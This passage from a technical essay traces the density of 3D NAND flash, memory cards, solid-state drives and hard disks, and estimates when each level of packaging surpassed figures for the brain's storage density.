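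At 15 nanometres, each cell covers 900 square nanometres. If two-bit cells filled the whole surface of a chip, they would store about 2.2 gigabits per square millimetre, but real chips stored less because other circuits took up space. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) describes how manufacturers turned to stacking as it became harder to add capacity with finer lines.

Samsung began producing the first stacked chips, a design called 3D NAND, in 2013, with 24 layers. The factory deposits alternating films on the wafer, then etches narrow holes through all of them. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch*, the factory then coats the wall of each hole, first with insulation, then with a film that traps electrons, and finally with the silicon channel. Every second film in the finished stack is a metal sheet called a word line, which serves as the gate for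 all the holes that pass through it. Each point where a hole crosses a word line is one cell. A single round of etching therefore creates cells in many layers at once, whereas stacking separately made flat layers would mean repeating the expensive patterning steps for each layer.

Stacked cells could also be much larger than flat ones. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) notes that early stacked chips used 30–50 nanometre manufacturing processes, compared with 10–15 nanometres for the last flat chips. In the 64-layer chip from Intel and Micron that TechInsights measured in 2017, each layer held about 23 million cells per square millimetre, so each cell took up about 43,000 square nanometres, nearly fifty times the area of a flat 15-nanometre cell.

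The first 24-layer chip stored 128 gigabits at two bits per cell, according to the title of a conference paper cited in *Coding scheme for 3D vertical flash memory* (2014). If its cells were as closely packed as those in the 64-layer chip, it held about 1.1 gigabits per square millimetre. The first stacked chips were therefore probably no denser than the best flat ones, but manufacturers could now raise density by adding layers.

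### Areal density from 2014 to 2026

The densest flash chip that any manufacturer had described in detail by late 2026 comes from KIOXIA and its American partner Sandisk. It has 332 layers, stores four bits per cell and holds 2 terabits. KIOXIA's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) gives its areal density as 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre. The two companies presented it in February 2026 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), where chip makers often show designs a year or more before they sell them. Mellor's *Kioxia sample shipping 332-layer 3D NAND* (2026) reported in July that KIOXIA had begun sending customers samples of the 332-layer generation.

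The table lists this chip with some of its predecessors. The 2022 density comes from measurements by Tan (2023), in *Latest 3D NAND Products from YMTC, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron*. The 2024 and 2025 densities come from a list of about 35 chips compiled by Günsch, in *Samsung V11*, and the release dates of those chips come from Tom's Hardware's *Inside the future of 3D NAND*. The last column gives areal density divided by the number of layers and the number of bits per cell, which shows how tightly the cells are packed in each layer.

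| Year | Chip | Layers | Bits per cell | Gigabits per mm² | Million cells per mm² in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Samsung | 24 | 2 | about 1.1 (estimate) | 23 (assumed) |
| 2017 | Intel and Micron | 64 | 3 | 4.4 | 23 |
| 2020 | Micron | 176 | 3 | 10.3 | 19 |
| 2022 | YMTC | 232 | 3 | 15.0 | 22 |
| 2024 | Micron | 276 | 3 | 21.0 | 25 |
| 2025 | Samsung | 286 | 4 | 28.5 | 25 |
| 2026 | KIOXIA and Sandisk | 332 | 4 | 37.6 | 28 |

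From 2014 to 2026, areal density grew about 34% a year, doubling every 2.4 years. This rate depends on an estimated starting point. From 2017 to 2026, density grew 27% a year, doubling every 2.9 years. Lauhoff and Shahidi report growth of 31% a year from 2012 to 2025.

Density has risen 8.5-fold since 2017, and this growth can be split into its causes, as Moore did for early chips. Adding layers contributed a factor of 5.2, storing a fourth bit per cell a factor of 1.33, and tighter packing within each layer a factor of only 1.24. Without the fourth bit, density would have grown 23% a year. Flash makers have hardly shrunk the footprint of a cell in nine years, so most of the growth depended on building taller stacks.

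More layers do not guarantee a denser chip, however. Samsung's tenth generation, V10, has more than 400 layers and stores three bits per cell. Samsung's *V10 BV-NAND* gives a density gain of more than 58% over the previous generation. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung unveils 10th Gen V-NAND* gives densities of 28 gigabits per square millimetre for V10 and 17 for its predecessor, which imply a gain of 65%, but Günsch lists the 17 as unconfirmed. Günsch also estimates that the three-bit version of KIOXIA's 332-layer chip stores 29.1 gigabits per square millimetre, slightly more than V10, even though it has far fewer layers.

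The circuits and contacts around the cells are part of the reason. Both companies now make the cell array on one wafer and its control circuits on another, then bond the two face to face, so the circuits take up little extra surface. The electrical contacts between the wafers still need space. KIOXIA divided its chip into six blocks and arranged them in a single row instead of a two-by-three grid. This layout needs fewer contacts and makes the die smaller. Samsung's denser V10 array needs more control circuits but leaves less area beneath it for them, so its engineers had to shrink the transistors and merge circuits with similar functions.

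Chips on the market are a little behind those presented at conferences. TrendForce's *The Race to 400-Layer NAND* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Samsung's most advanced commercial flash still had 286 layers, and KIOXIA's had 218. TechInsights found SK hynix's 321-layer chip in a commercial product early in 2026. TechInsights' *SK hynix H25GTD0 321-Layer (V9) 1 Tb TLC 3D NAND* gives the chip's measured density as 23.52 gigabits per square millimetre.

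### What stacking adds per unit of volume

Suppose every layer stores *a* bits per square millimetre and is *p* millimetres thick, counting the insulation between it and the next layer. The thickness *p* is the layer pitch. A chip with *N* layers then has an areal density of *aN*. Its array is *Np* millimetres tall, so the volumetric density of the array is

**aN / Np = a / p**

Adding layers does not change density per unit of volume, because a stack twice as tall holds twice as many bits in twice the volume.

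Two Micron chips in Tan's comparison have the same layer pitch of 56 nanometres, but one has 128 layers and the other 176. The 176-layer chip has 33% higher areal density, at 10.27 gigabits per square millimetre compared with 7.75. Its stack is also taller, at 11 micrometres compared with 9, so the array's density per unit volume is only 8% higher, at about 930 billion bits per cubic millimetre compared with 860 billion. This small gain occurs because part of each stack's height stores no data, and that part is a smaller share of the taller stack.

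YMTC, a Chinese manufacturer, gained more density by making the layers thinner. Between its 128-layer and 232-layer chips, the layer pitch fell from 58 to 48 nanometres. Areal density rose 77%, and the array's density by volume rose 23%, from about 960 billion to 1.18 trillion bits per cubic millimetre. Samsung and SK hynix had already reached nearly the same array density with 176 layers.

The stack height of KIOXIA's 332-layer chip is not available, and the best guide to it is SK hynix's 321-layer chip. TechInsights' *SK hynix 321-Layer 4D NAND* uses a photograph of the prototype to estimate a layer pitch of about 40 nanometres and an expected total of 345 word lines. The firm later examined the finished chip and counted 346 gates. The 25 extra gates store no data; they select a column of cells or act as buffers at the ends of each section of the stack. At 40 nanometres each, 346 gates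 give a stack height of 13.8 micrometres and an array density of about 1.7 trillion bits per cubic millimetre.

If KIOXIA's chip also has 25 extra gates and a pitch of 40 nanometres, its stack is 14.3 micrometres tall. Dividing 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre by that height gives 2.6 trillion bits per cubic millimetre. If the pitch is 48 nanometres, as in YMTC's 232-layer chip, the stack is 17.1 micrometres tall and the density is 2.2 trillion bits per cubic millimetre. Both estimates are roughly double the density of the best arrays in Tan's comparison.

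If KIOXIA grinds the whole die to a thickness of 30–40 micrometres, the range EE Times reported for the previous generation, the die holds 0.94 to 1.25 trillion bits per cubic millimetre, or about 1.1 trillion at 35 micrometres.

Unlike the array, the die does gain from extra layers, because its silicon base, control circuits and wiring serve more bits. If these inactive parts have a total thickness of *t*, the density of the die is

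**aN / (Np + t)**

For a die 35 micrometres thick with an array of 14.3 micrometres, *t* is about 21 micrometres. Doubling the layers to 664 would double the areal density to 75 gigabits per square millimetre, but the die would become 49 micrometres thick, so its volumetric density would rise only 42%, to 1.5 trillion bits per cubic millimetre. Adding more layers could never raise it above 2.6 trillion, the density of the array itself.

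Grinding away more silicon can also raise density, and manufacturers have already made flat chips thinner than 30 micrometres. Digitimes describes a Samsung package of eight flat dies, each only 15 micrometres thick. If all the inactive parts of KIOXIA's chip came to 15 micrometres, the die would be 29 micrometres thick and hold about 1.3 trillion bits per cubic millimetre. That is only a fifth more than a 35-micrometre die would hold, so further thinning can add little more density.

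### Thinner layers, narrower cells and more bits

To raise the density of the array, manufacturers must make each layer thinner, fit more cells into it or store more bits in each cell.

Chipmakers have mostly raised density by making the layers thinner. Reducing the pitch from 40 nanometres to 30 would raise the array's density by a third. However, imec's *NAND flash, industry’s primary storage technology* explains that a thinner word line also makes a shorter gate, which has less control over the channel and lets neighbouring cells interfere with each other. Electrons can also escape, because the film that traps them runs unbroken down the whole hole, and in a thin layer they need to drift only a short way along it to leave their cell.

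Chang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Deteriorated Non-Linear Interference in 3D NAND Cell With Word-Line Pitch Scaling*, found that reducing the word-line pitch from 63 to 50 nanometres greatly reduced the voltage range for storing data. This matters because that range must hold 8 or 16 separate levels. Thinner insulation between the word lines also breaks down at a lower voltage. *Vertical NAND in a Ferroelectric-driven Paradigm Shift* (2025) warns that the voltages needed for writing can then make the entire stack fail, and argues for cells that work at lower voltages.

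Thinner metal word lines also have higher electrical resistance, so their voltage changes more slowly and the chip takes longer to reach its data, as Blocks and Files explains. Manufacturers are replacing tungsten with molybdenum, which conducts better in very thin lines. Samsung introduced it in its 286-layer flash, and TrendForce reports that SK hynix is adopting it for some of the word lines in its next chip. StorageNewsletter's *Pure-Metal Replacement Gate for Reliable 30nm Pitch Scaled 3D NAND Flash* (2024) reports that researchers at imec have used molybdenum gates in a test device with a 30-nanometre pitch. They also propose leaving air gaps between the word lines to reduce interference. A third more density from thinner layers therefore looks achievable, but halving the pitch again would need a different kind of cell.

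Narrower cells could in theory bring a larger gain. The holes cannot shrink much further, because each must fit insulation, trapping film and a channel, and narrower holes are harder to etch straight through hundreds of layers. Blocks and Files describes imec's proposed alternative, which places cells along the flat walls of a trench instead of around a hole. This would cut the spacing between cells from an effective 140 nanometres to about 30. If the spacing shrank that much in both directions, each layer would hold about twenty times as many cells. Imec's *The success story of NAND Flash memory* gives 2030 as the expected introduction date. No manufacturer has announced a product that uses the design, and wiring and insulation will probably reduce the gain in a design this different.

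Each extra bit per cell raises density by a smaller percentage but doubles the number of charge levels. Going from three bits to four adds 33%, from four to five 25% and from five to six 20%. Writing also becomes slower because the chip must set the charge in each cell more exactly. It raises the charge in small steps and checks the result after each one. KIOXIA's chip normally makes two checks per level, one slightly below the target and one at it. The company runs them in parallel, which makes writing 4.2% faster. Even so, its four-bit chip writes a little over 85 megabytes per second, compared with just over 200 for its earlier three-bit chip, according to Günsch.

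Günsch reports in *Solidigm zur ISSCC* that Solidigm, SK hynix's subsidiary, plans to present a five-bit-per-cell flash chip at ISSCC in February 2027. The chip has about 240 layers, holds 2.5 terabits and reaches 31 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 28.5 for Samsung's four-bit-per-cell chip, which has 286 layers. The extra bit adds no height, so it raises density per unit of volume as much as density per unit of area. But the chip must distinguish 32 levels in each cell, which requires more error correction. Solidigm intends it for large data centres, and Günsch suggests that it would suit data that is rarely rewritten.

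### The plans for 1,000 layers

Adding layers remains the industry's main plan, even though it does little to raise the density of the array. In February 2027, Samsung will present its eleventh generation, V11, with more than 500 layers and three bits per cell. Downing (2026), in *Samsung to reveal 500-plus-layer NAND with 1.5Tb per die in February*, gives its areal density as 42 gigabits per square millimetre. A four-bit version with equally dense cells would reach 56. Micron plans to start mass-producing a chip with more than 400 layers in the second half of 2027 and promises about twice the density of its 276-layer generation. In *G11 NAND*, Günsch takes this to mean about 42 gigabits per square millimetre, but cautions that Micron has not said whether it is comparing chips with the same number of bits per cell.

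Several manufacturers want to reach about 1,000 layers. Etching the holes is one obstacle. SK hynix and Samsung already build their tallest stacks in three sections, each with its own holes, and join them into continuous columns. Warping is another obstacle. Every film pulls slightly on the silicon beneath it, and hundreds of films can bend a wafer so much that machines can no longer process it accurately. For V10, Samsung's engineers reduced this warping by changing materials and limiting the heat of each step. Taller stacks also increase the electrical capacitance of the word lines, which increases power use and slows the chip. To compensate, V10 lowers the voltage by more than 70% on sections of the stack that are not being written.

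TrendForce cites industry estimates that one wafer can support about 500 layers if it carries only memory cells. Samsung plans to exceed that limit by bonding wafers that each carry part of the stack. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, a chip technology conference, it showed a 900-layer prototype made from two bonded stacks of 450. Mujtaba reports in *Samsung bonds two 450-layer NAND cells into one chip* that Samsung used a redesigned clamp to hold the warped wafers flat and corrected for misalignment between the two patterns. The holes in each stack need be no deeper than those in a 450-layer chip, but each finished wafer requires the factory to process an extra wafer of cells, so the cost per bit may fall much less than density rises.

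The dates for these plans conflict. Mujtaba gives 2030 as the target for 1,000 layers, but also reports that Samsung aims for 420 layers by 2029 and more than 560 by 2030, with 1,000 after that. The dates for 420 and 560 layers are hard to reconcile with Samsung's other announcements. V10 already has more than 400 layers, and TrendForce reported in June 2026 that Samsung planned to mass-produce it in the second half of that year, though equipment orders had hardly begun in May. V11 will pass 500 layers on paper in early 2027. Perhaps the 2029 and 2030 dates refer to wide commercial use or to a different product line.

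Past forecasts have been both too low and too high. *Critical Need for a National Initiative in Low Temperature Plasma Research* (2020) reproduces the industry's 2015 roadmap, which forecast 128 to 192 layers in 2024 and 384 to 512 in 2030. Chips had 276 and 286 layers in 2024. The roadmap also assumed that stacked cells would never store more than three bits. KIOXIA overestimated progress in 2024, when it predicted 1,000 layers and 100 gigabits per square millimetre by 2027, according to TechRadar's *SSD rival to Samsung reveals road to petabyte SSDs*. To meet that target, the company would have to multiply the density of its newest chip by 2.7 in about a year. TrendForce reports that SK hynix also reduced a planned 400-layer chip to 375 layers because the taller stack was too complicated to make.

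The number of layers grew about 20% a year from 2017 to 2026. At that rate, chips would go from 332 layers to 1,000 in about 2032. Reaching 1,000 in 2030 would require growth of 32% a year, so the early 2030s seem more likely unless bonding several stacks becomes routine.

With KIOXIA's present cells, 1,000 layers would hold about 113 gigabits per square millimetre, three times as many as today. The array would be 43 micrometres tall and still store 2.6 trillion bits per cubic millimetre. If the inactive parts of the die stayed 21 micrometres thick, the density of the whole die would rise by about two-thirds, to 1.8 trillion. Thicker dies also take up more of the limited height of a package. *Vertical NAND in a Ferroelectric-driven Paradigm Shift* calls taller stacks infeasible for this reason. Samsung's and Micron's plans suggest that this is too strong, but in a package of 32 dies, an extra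 14 micrometres per die adds almost half a millimetre to a package that is less than 2 millimetres high.

### When the chip passed the brain

KIOXIA's 332-layer die stores about 1.1 trillion bits per cubic millimetre, hundreds of times the synaptic figure of 1 to 1.5 billion. Almost all of the difference comes from the size of the storage elements, since each flash cell holds 4 bits and a synapse in cortex holds an estimated 2 to 3. Cortex has half a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, or about 2 cubic micrometres of tissue for each. A flash cell takes up about 0.0015 cubic micrometres of the array, so about 1,300 would fit in that space.

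Flash memory passed the synaptic figure for storage density long before the first stacked chip. Even if the 24-layer chip of 2014 was 50 micrometres thick, it held about 22 billion bits per cubic millimetre, more than ten times the synaptic figure. The crossing date must therefore be estimated from flat flash, whose density depends on its half pitch. Suppose that cells cover half of the die, each cell stores two bits and the die is 50 micrometres thick. Such a die matches the synaptic figure when it stores 50 to 75 megabits per square millimetre, which requires a half pitch of about 70 to 58 nanometres. Manufacturers reached this range between about 2005 and 2007, so 2006 is a reasonable crossing date for the die.

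Die thickness is the main source of error. A die 100 micrometres thick needs twice the areal density, so its half pitch has to be about 50 to 41 nanometres, which manufacturers reached roughly two years later. A thinner die would have matched the brain's density earlier.

Digitimes describes Samsung's 2009 dies, which were 15 micrometres thick, as 32-gigabit chips of the 30-nanometre class, meaning a half pitch between 30 and 39 nanometres. Under the same assumptions about their cells, they held 11 to 19 billion bits per cubic millimetre. Exceptionally thin dies were therefore already close to or above the upper synaptic figure of 12 billion. A die 50 micrometres thick needed a half pitch of about 20 nanometres to match that figure, and flash reached that half pitch around 2011.

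Flash memory passed the behavioural figure of 1,000 bits per cubic millimetre before becoming a common product. Samsung described a 32-megabit flash chip in 1995. Even if that chip covered a full square centimetre and was as thick as an unground wafer, it would still have held about 400,000 bits per cubic millimetre.

| Brain estimate | Bits per cubic millimetre | KIOXIA's array (2026) compared with it | KIOXIA's die (2026) compared with it | Year the flash die crossed |
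|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural figure | about 1,000 | over 2 billion times | about 1 billion times | before 1995 |
| Synaptic figure | 1 to 1.5 billion | 1,500 to 2,600 times | 600 to 1,250 times | about 2006 |
| Upper synaptic figure | about 12 billion | 180 to 220 times | 80 to 100 times | 2009 to 2011 |

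## Memory cards and solid-state drives: when packaged flash passed the brain

A bare flash die passed the synaptic figure around 2006. Memory cards and solid-state drives also contain plastic, circuit boards and air, so cards reached the same density about four years after the die, and drives ten to twelve years after it.

In the mid-1990s, even the silicon was far less dense than the brain. In *Neural Networks*, a review of the physics of brain models, Horner and Kühn (1996) put the packing density of synapses at about a billion per square millimetre and that of electronic devices at a thousandth of this. They gave the typical size of a synapse as 0.1 micrometres and that of the smallest structures on a chip as about five times as large.

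Because the brain is a solid organ, its density per square millimetre is probably best read as a count of all the synapses beneath a square millimetre of its surface. Horner and Kühn describe the cortex as about 2 millimetres thick, so the count comes to half a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, the same value that Karbowski and Urban used for the synaptic figure.

On the electronic side, with lines half a micrometre wide, a flat memory cell covers at least one square micrometre, so at most a million cells fit on a square millimetre. If each cell stored one bit and the silicon was 0.8 millimetres thick, like a modern wafer before grinding, the chip held about 1.25 million bits per cubic millimetre. That is roughly a thousandth of the synaptic figure, so the ratio also holds for bits per volume.

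Manufacturers closed this thousandfold gap in about ten years. Shrinking the half pitch from 500 nanometres to about 64 multiplied the number of cells per unit of area by 60. Storing a second bit in each cell doubled the density, and grinding the die to a thickness of 50 micrometres multiplied it by another 16. Control circuits covered about half of the die, which halved the total gain. Without the grinding, flash would have needed four more doublings in density to match the brain.

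### A petabyte of memory cards

The microSD card, the smallest common memory card, is little more than a flash package. It contains one or more dies and a controller chip in a thin plastic body, with metal contacts on the back. In 2014, SanDisk had recently introduced a 128-gigabyte (GB) card measuring 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, or 165 cubic millimetres. In *Memory storage density*, a post on the forum of a science fiction project, Omeganian (2014) estimated that 8,000 of these cards would fit inside a brain. Together they would hold just over a petabyte, and Omeganian concluded that consumer technology had at last reached the high-end estimates of the brain's memory density.

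The arithmetic is correct. A volume of 1.25 litres holds about 7,600 rectangular blocks of that size, and a microSD card is slightly smaller than a full block because part of one edge is cut away. Each card stored about 6.2 billion bits per cubic millimetre, which is four to six times the synaptic figure but half the upper synaptic figure. The milestone Omeganian announced was already several years old by the synaptic figure, but the cards had not yet reached it by the upper one.

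A microSD card of 165 cubic millimetres has to hold 21 to 31 GB to match the synaptic figure. Cards of 32 GB, the first standard capacity above that range, went on sale in 2010. The upper synaptic figure requires about 248 GB, and the first card to pass it was the 256 GB card of 2016, with 12.4 billion bits per cubic millimetre. The 200 GB card of 2015 came close, at 9.7 billion. The behavioural figure requires only about 20 kilobytes, far less than any microSD card has ever held.

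In 2026 the largest microSD cards on sale hold 2 TB. Sandisk lists its version at 14.99 by 10.92 by 1.02 millimetres, or 167 cubic millimetres. If we use 165 to keep the comparison with 2014 simple, a 2 TB card stores about 97 billion bits per cubic millimetre, eight times the upper synaptic figure. Omeganian's 8,000 cards would now hold 16 petabytes. The 160 to 230 terabytes estimated for a brain-sized piece of cortex would fit on 80 to 115 cards, which together take up about a tablespoon.

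The cost of a petabyte on memory cards has fallen to about a seventh, while density has risen 16-fold. Omeganian put the cost of the 2014 petabyte at about a million dollars, or $125 a card. Jennings (2026), in *Enjoy exceptional value on this 2TB Team Group Pro+ microSD card*, reports a sale price of $289.99 for a 2 TB card, so a petabyte on 500 cards costs about $145,000.

A 16-fold rise in twelve years is a doubling every three years, or about 26% a year. The areal density of flash chips has grown at almost the same rate since 2017.

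Density may soon double again. TechSpot's *SanDisk's massive 8TB SD cards are finally close to launch* (2026) reported in June that several manufacturers expected to sell cards of 4 and 8 TB "shortly". A planned 4 TB microSD card would store about 194 billion bits per cubic millimetre. The 8 TB card is a full-size SD card, 32 by 24 by 2.1 millimetres, with twice the capacity of the planned microSD card but almost ten times the volume. It would store only about 40 billion bits per cubic millimetre, much less than the 2 TB microSD cards already on sale.

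### The 100-petabyte target

A far more demanding target is 100 petabytes in 1,500 cubic centimetres, a space somewhat larger than an average brain. In 2015, storing that much on 200 GB cards would have taken half a million cards with a total volume of 82,500 cubic centimetres, 55 times the target. A reasonable guess at the time was that discarding the plastic and the contacts would reduce this factor to about 30.

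That guess was, if anything, a little cautious. The target is about 533 billion bits per cubic millimetre. The 24-layer chip of 2014 stored roughly 22 billion bits in the same volume if its die was 50 micrometres thick, so bare dies would have needed about 24 times the density to reach the target.

With the 2 TB cards of 2026, 1,500 cubic centimetres holds about 9,100 cards and 18 petabytes. The shortfall is now a factor of 5.5. The full 100 petabytes would need 50,000 cards, which would take up 8.25 litres and cost about $14.5 million at the sale price.

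Bare dies have passed the target. KIOXIA's 332-layer die stores about 1.1 trillion bits per cubic millimetre if it is 35 micrometres thick, and at that density the same space would hold about 200 petabytes. To reach the target, a die 35 micrometres thick needs an areal density of 18.7 gigabits per square millimetre, and one 45 micrometres thick needs 24. The best chips passed 18.7 gigabits per square millimetre in 2024 and 24 in 2025.

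The gap in storage density between a bare die and a card has therefore grown to a factor of 11. A 2 TB card would need only eight of the new 2-terabit dies. Each covers about 54 square millimetres, a third of the card's surface, and a stack of eight would be less than 0.3 millimetres high, so the silicon would fill only 9% of the card's volume. The controller, wiring and outer shell need some of the remaining space, but much of it could hold more dies.

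Even the densest packages fall short of the target. KIOXIA's 32-die package of 2025 stores 206 billion bits per cubic millimetre and would need to be 2.6 times denser to reach it. TechRadar reports in *Kioxia, SanDisk show off the tiny chip* that the new generation of chips is 60% denser. If all of that gain carried over to the package, it would store about 330 billion bits per cubic millimetre and would still need to be 1.6 times denser.

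Nothing known about synapses supports this target. At half a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, it allows more than 1,000 bits per synapse. Spine sizes in the cortex suggest 2 to 3 bits, and Collins and Jin's estimate for strength and wiring together is 5 to 10. Recording a synapse's chemical state might take 1,000 bits, but most of them would describe how the synapse works, not what the person remembers. As an estimate of human memory, 100 petabytes is about 360 to 530 times the synaptic figure and 44 times the upper one.

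### Solid-state drives

A solid-state drive holds much more than a memory card but is less dense, because its flash packages share the case with a lot of other hardware. The largest drive KIOXIA lists, in the E3.L server format, holds 245.76 TB and measures 142.2 by 76 by 7.5 millimetres. It stores about 24 billion bits per cubic millimetre, a quarter of the density of a 2 TB microSD card.

The drive's 31 flash packages fill only about 12% of its volume. Some of the rest holds capacitors, which power the drive long enough to finish saving its data if the electricity fails.

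The same flash gives very different densities in different formats. The storage standards association SNIA lists the dimensions of E3.S, a shorter version of the E3.L drive format.

| Format | Dimensions in millimetres | KIOXIA's largest capacity | Bits per cubic millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-inch | 100.45 × 69.85 × 15 | 122.88 TB | 9.3 billion |
| E3.S | 112.75 × 76 × 7.5 | 122.88 TB | 15 billion |
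| E3.L | 142.2 × 76 × 7.5 | 245.76 TB | 24 billion |

When KIOXIA announced the 245.76 TB capacity in July 2025, it also promised a 2.5-inch version, which would have stored about 19 billion bits per cubic millimetre. But KIOXIA's product page for the 2.5-inch format lists capacities only up to 122.88 TB, and a guide to the series from KIOXIA (2026) gives the same limit. KIOXIA does list the higher capacity for its E3.L drive, which is smaller than the 2.5-inch format and therefore denser. Fifteen E3.L drives fit in the volume of a brain and hold 3.7 petabytes.

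Larger drives are coming, though they may not be much denser. Downing (2026), in *Enterprise SSD roadmaps examined*, reports that drives of about 245 TB are shipping and manufacturers have scheduled 512 TB drives for 2027. TechRadar's *DapuStor just built a monster drive that could shrink data centers* describes a 512 TB drive that DapuStor unveiled in August 2026. It uses a longer and thicker format called E2, nominally 200 by 76 by 9.5 millimetres, and would store about 28 billion bits per cubic millimetre. Doubling the capacity therefore raises density by only about 17%.

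A 2.5-inch drive 15 millimetres thick has to hold 13 to 20 TB to match the synaptic figure. Samsung's 15.36 TB drive passed the lower end of that range in 2016, and its 30.72 TB drive passed the upper end in 2018. Matching the upper synaptic figure would take 158 TB in this format, more than KIOXIA offers. It takes 96 TB in the newer E3.S format and 122 TB in E3.L, and drives in both formats have passed those thresholds. KIOXIA announced its E3.L drive in 2025, and drives of the same capacity were shipping by late 2026.

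Reaching the 100-petabyte target would take 407 E3.L drives with a combined volume of 33 litres, 22 times the space allowed. An E3.L drive typically uses 30 watts when active and 5 when idle, so the 18 drives that fit in 1,500 cubic centimetres would draw about 540 watts if all were busy. With no air between them, they would overheat. But flash keeps its data without power, so a device that read only a small part of its memory at a time could leave most of the drives switched off.

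Measured by the volume of a whole rack, flash has only just reached about the same storage density as the brain. *Kioxia and Dell squeeze 157PB of flash storage* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a single rack with 640 of the 245.76 TB drives. If the rack is 0.6 metres wide, 1.2 deep and 2 tall, it stores about 0.9 billion bits per cubic millimetre, slightly less than the synaptic figure. The drives take up less than 4% of the rack, and servers, cables and air take up the rest. This comparison is harsh on flash, because the brain's volume leaves out the heart and lungs it relies on.

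### Crossing dates by packaging and target

The table gives the crossing date for each level of packaging. The future dates assume that density keeps doubling every three years. Cards have kept roughly that pace since 2014, and so have 2.5-inch drives, whose largest capacity rose from 15.36 TB in 2016 to 122.88 TB in 2025.

| Level | Bits per cubic millimetre, latest product | Synaptic figure | Upper synaptic figure | 100 petabytes in 1,500 cm³ |
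|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | about 1.1 trillion | about 2006 | 2009 to 2011 | 2024 to 2025 |
| Package | at least 206 billion | by 2009 | by 2016 | about 2030 |
| microSD card | 97 billion | 2010 | 2016 | about 2034 |
| Solid-state drive | 24 billion | 2016 to 2018 | 2025 to 2026 | about 2040 |
| Full rack | about 0.9 billion | not yet | not yet | not yet |

The dates for packages are the latest possible. Samsung's 2009 stack of eight thin dies held 256 gigabits, which would be 1.8 billion bits per cubic millimetre in a package the size of the one KIOXIA later used for eight dies (about 140 cubic millimetres). The latest possible date for passing the upper synaptic figure comes from the 256 GB card, because the flash inside a card must be at least as dense as the card as a whole.

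Packaging moves the crossing date by about a decade. Measured against the synaptic figure, the bare die passed the brain around 2006 and the finished drive between 2016 and 2018. For a card, using the upper synaptic figure delays the crossing from 2010 to 2016, and using the 100-petabyte target delays it to about 2034. That 24-year delay is roughly twice the gap between the bare die and the finished drive.

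This is why two calculations with almost the same card can give opposite answers. Omeganian's target of one petabyte in the volume of a brain requires about 6.4 billion bits per cubic millimetre, and a target of 100 petabytes in 1,500 cubic centimetres requires 83 times as much. The 200 GB card of 2015 had 1.5 times the density needed for the first target but only 1/55 of the density needed for the second. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how much the brain holds, so better data on flash would hardly narrow it.

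## Hard disks: fast growth that slowed

Solid-state drives passed the synaptic figure between 2016 and 2018, but hard disks have not reached it yet. In 2009 the largest hard disk held 2 TB, and if capacity had kept growing 40% a year, disks would have matched the brain's density between 2018 and 2020. Growth slowed sharply soon after 2009, and disks now seem likely to reach that density between about 2028 and 2033.

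### Grains, heat and noise

A hard disk drive contains a stack of spinning platters. Each side of a platter has a magnetic film 10 to 20 nanometres thick, made of separate metal grains roughly 8 nanometres across. Each grain is a magnet that can point up or down. A head on a moving arm flies a few nanometres above the film. To write a bit, an electromagnet in the head magnetises a small patch of grains in the same direction. To read it, a sensor in the head detects the patch's magnetic field.

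The densest disks of 2016 stored about 2 gigabits per square millimetre, so each bit had 500 square nanometres, enough for about eight magnetic grains. If a denser disk uses grains of the same size, each bit has fewer of them, and their irregular shapes make the bit's edges more ragged. The ratio of signal power to noise power falls roughly in proportion to the number of grains per bit.

Smaller grains would solve the noise problem, but heat can flip them. The average time before a grain reverses by itself is

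**t = t₀ × exp(KV / kT)**

where *V* is the grain's volume, *K* measures how strongly its material resists reversal, *T* is the absolute temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *t₀* is about a nanosecond. If KV/kT is 60, a grain keeps its direction for 3.6 billion years on average. Halving its volume reduces the ratio to 30 and the average time to three hours.

A material with a higher *K* allows smaller grains, but the field needed to write it rises roughly in proportion. The head's field is limited because the best alloys for its tip saturate at about 2.4 tesla. Engineers call this conflict between noise, stability and writability the recording trilemma.

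### Kryder's law

Around 2000, disks were still far enough from these limits that their density grew faster than that of chips. A 2005 article in *Scientific American* named the trend Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. The article reported a thousandfold increase within 15 years, which Gordon Moore called "flabbergasting".

The table shows the growth of areal density in five periods. The last value is Lauhoff and Shahidi's figure for the best disks of 2025.

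| Period | Bits per square millimetre, start and end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1990 | 3.1 to 155,000 | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 1990–2005 | 155,000 to 170 million | 60% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2010 | 170 million to 1.03 billion | 43% | 1.9 years |
| 2010–2016 | 1.03 to 2.0 billion | 12% | 6 years |
| 2016–2025 | 2.0 to 3.3 billion | 6% | 13 years |

Density grew fastest between about 1997 and 2002, when it nearly doubled every year. IBM had introduced a much more sensitive read sensor, which could detect the weaker magnetic fields of smaller patches.

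By 2005 disks were approaching the 0.16 to 0.31 gigabits per square millimetre at which engineers expected heat to limit designs with grains magnetised along the surface. Toshiba then sold the first drive with grains magnetised up or down. In this arrangement, a soft magnetic layer under the film acts as part of the write head and guides the field straight through the grains, so the head can write a material with a higher *K*. Density rose sixfold in five years.

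In 2007 engineers expected the new design to reach about 1.6 gigabits per square millimetre. It reached 2.0 in 2016 and then stalled. Seagate's densest disk in late 2021 stored less than 1% more per square millimetre than its densest of 2016.

The slowdown was already visible in 2010. David Rosenthal attributed it to the difficulty of moving to the next recording method, and added that the 2011 floods at disk factories in Thailand had made it worse.

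### Heat-assisted recording and its delay

The next method was heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), which resolves the trilemma by making the material easy to write only at the moment of writing. A laser in the head heats a spot on the film to more than 400 °C, where the grains lose nearly all their resistance to reversal. A moderate field sets their direction, and the spot cools within about a nanosecond. At room temperature the grains are very stable. HAMR disks use an iron-platinum alloy whose *K* is more than ten times that of the older cobalt alloys, so a stable grain can have less than a tenth of the volume and be as small as about 3 nanometres across.

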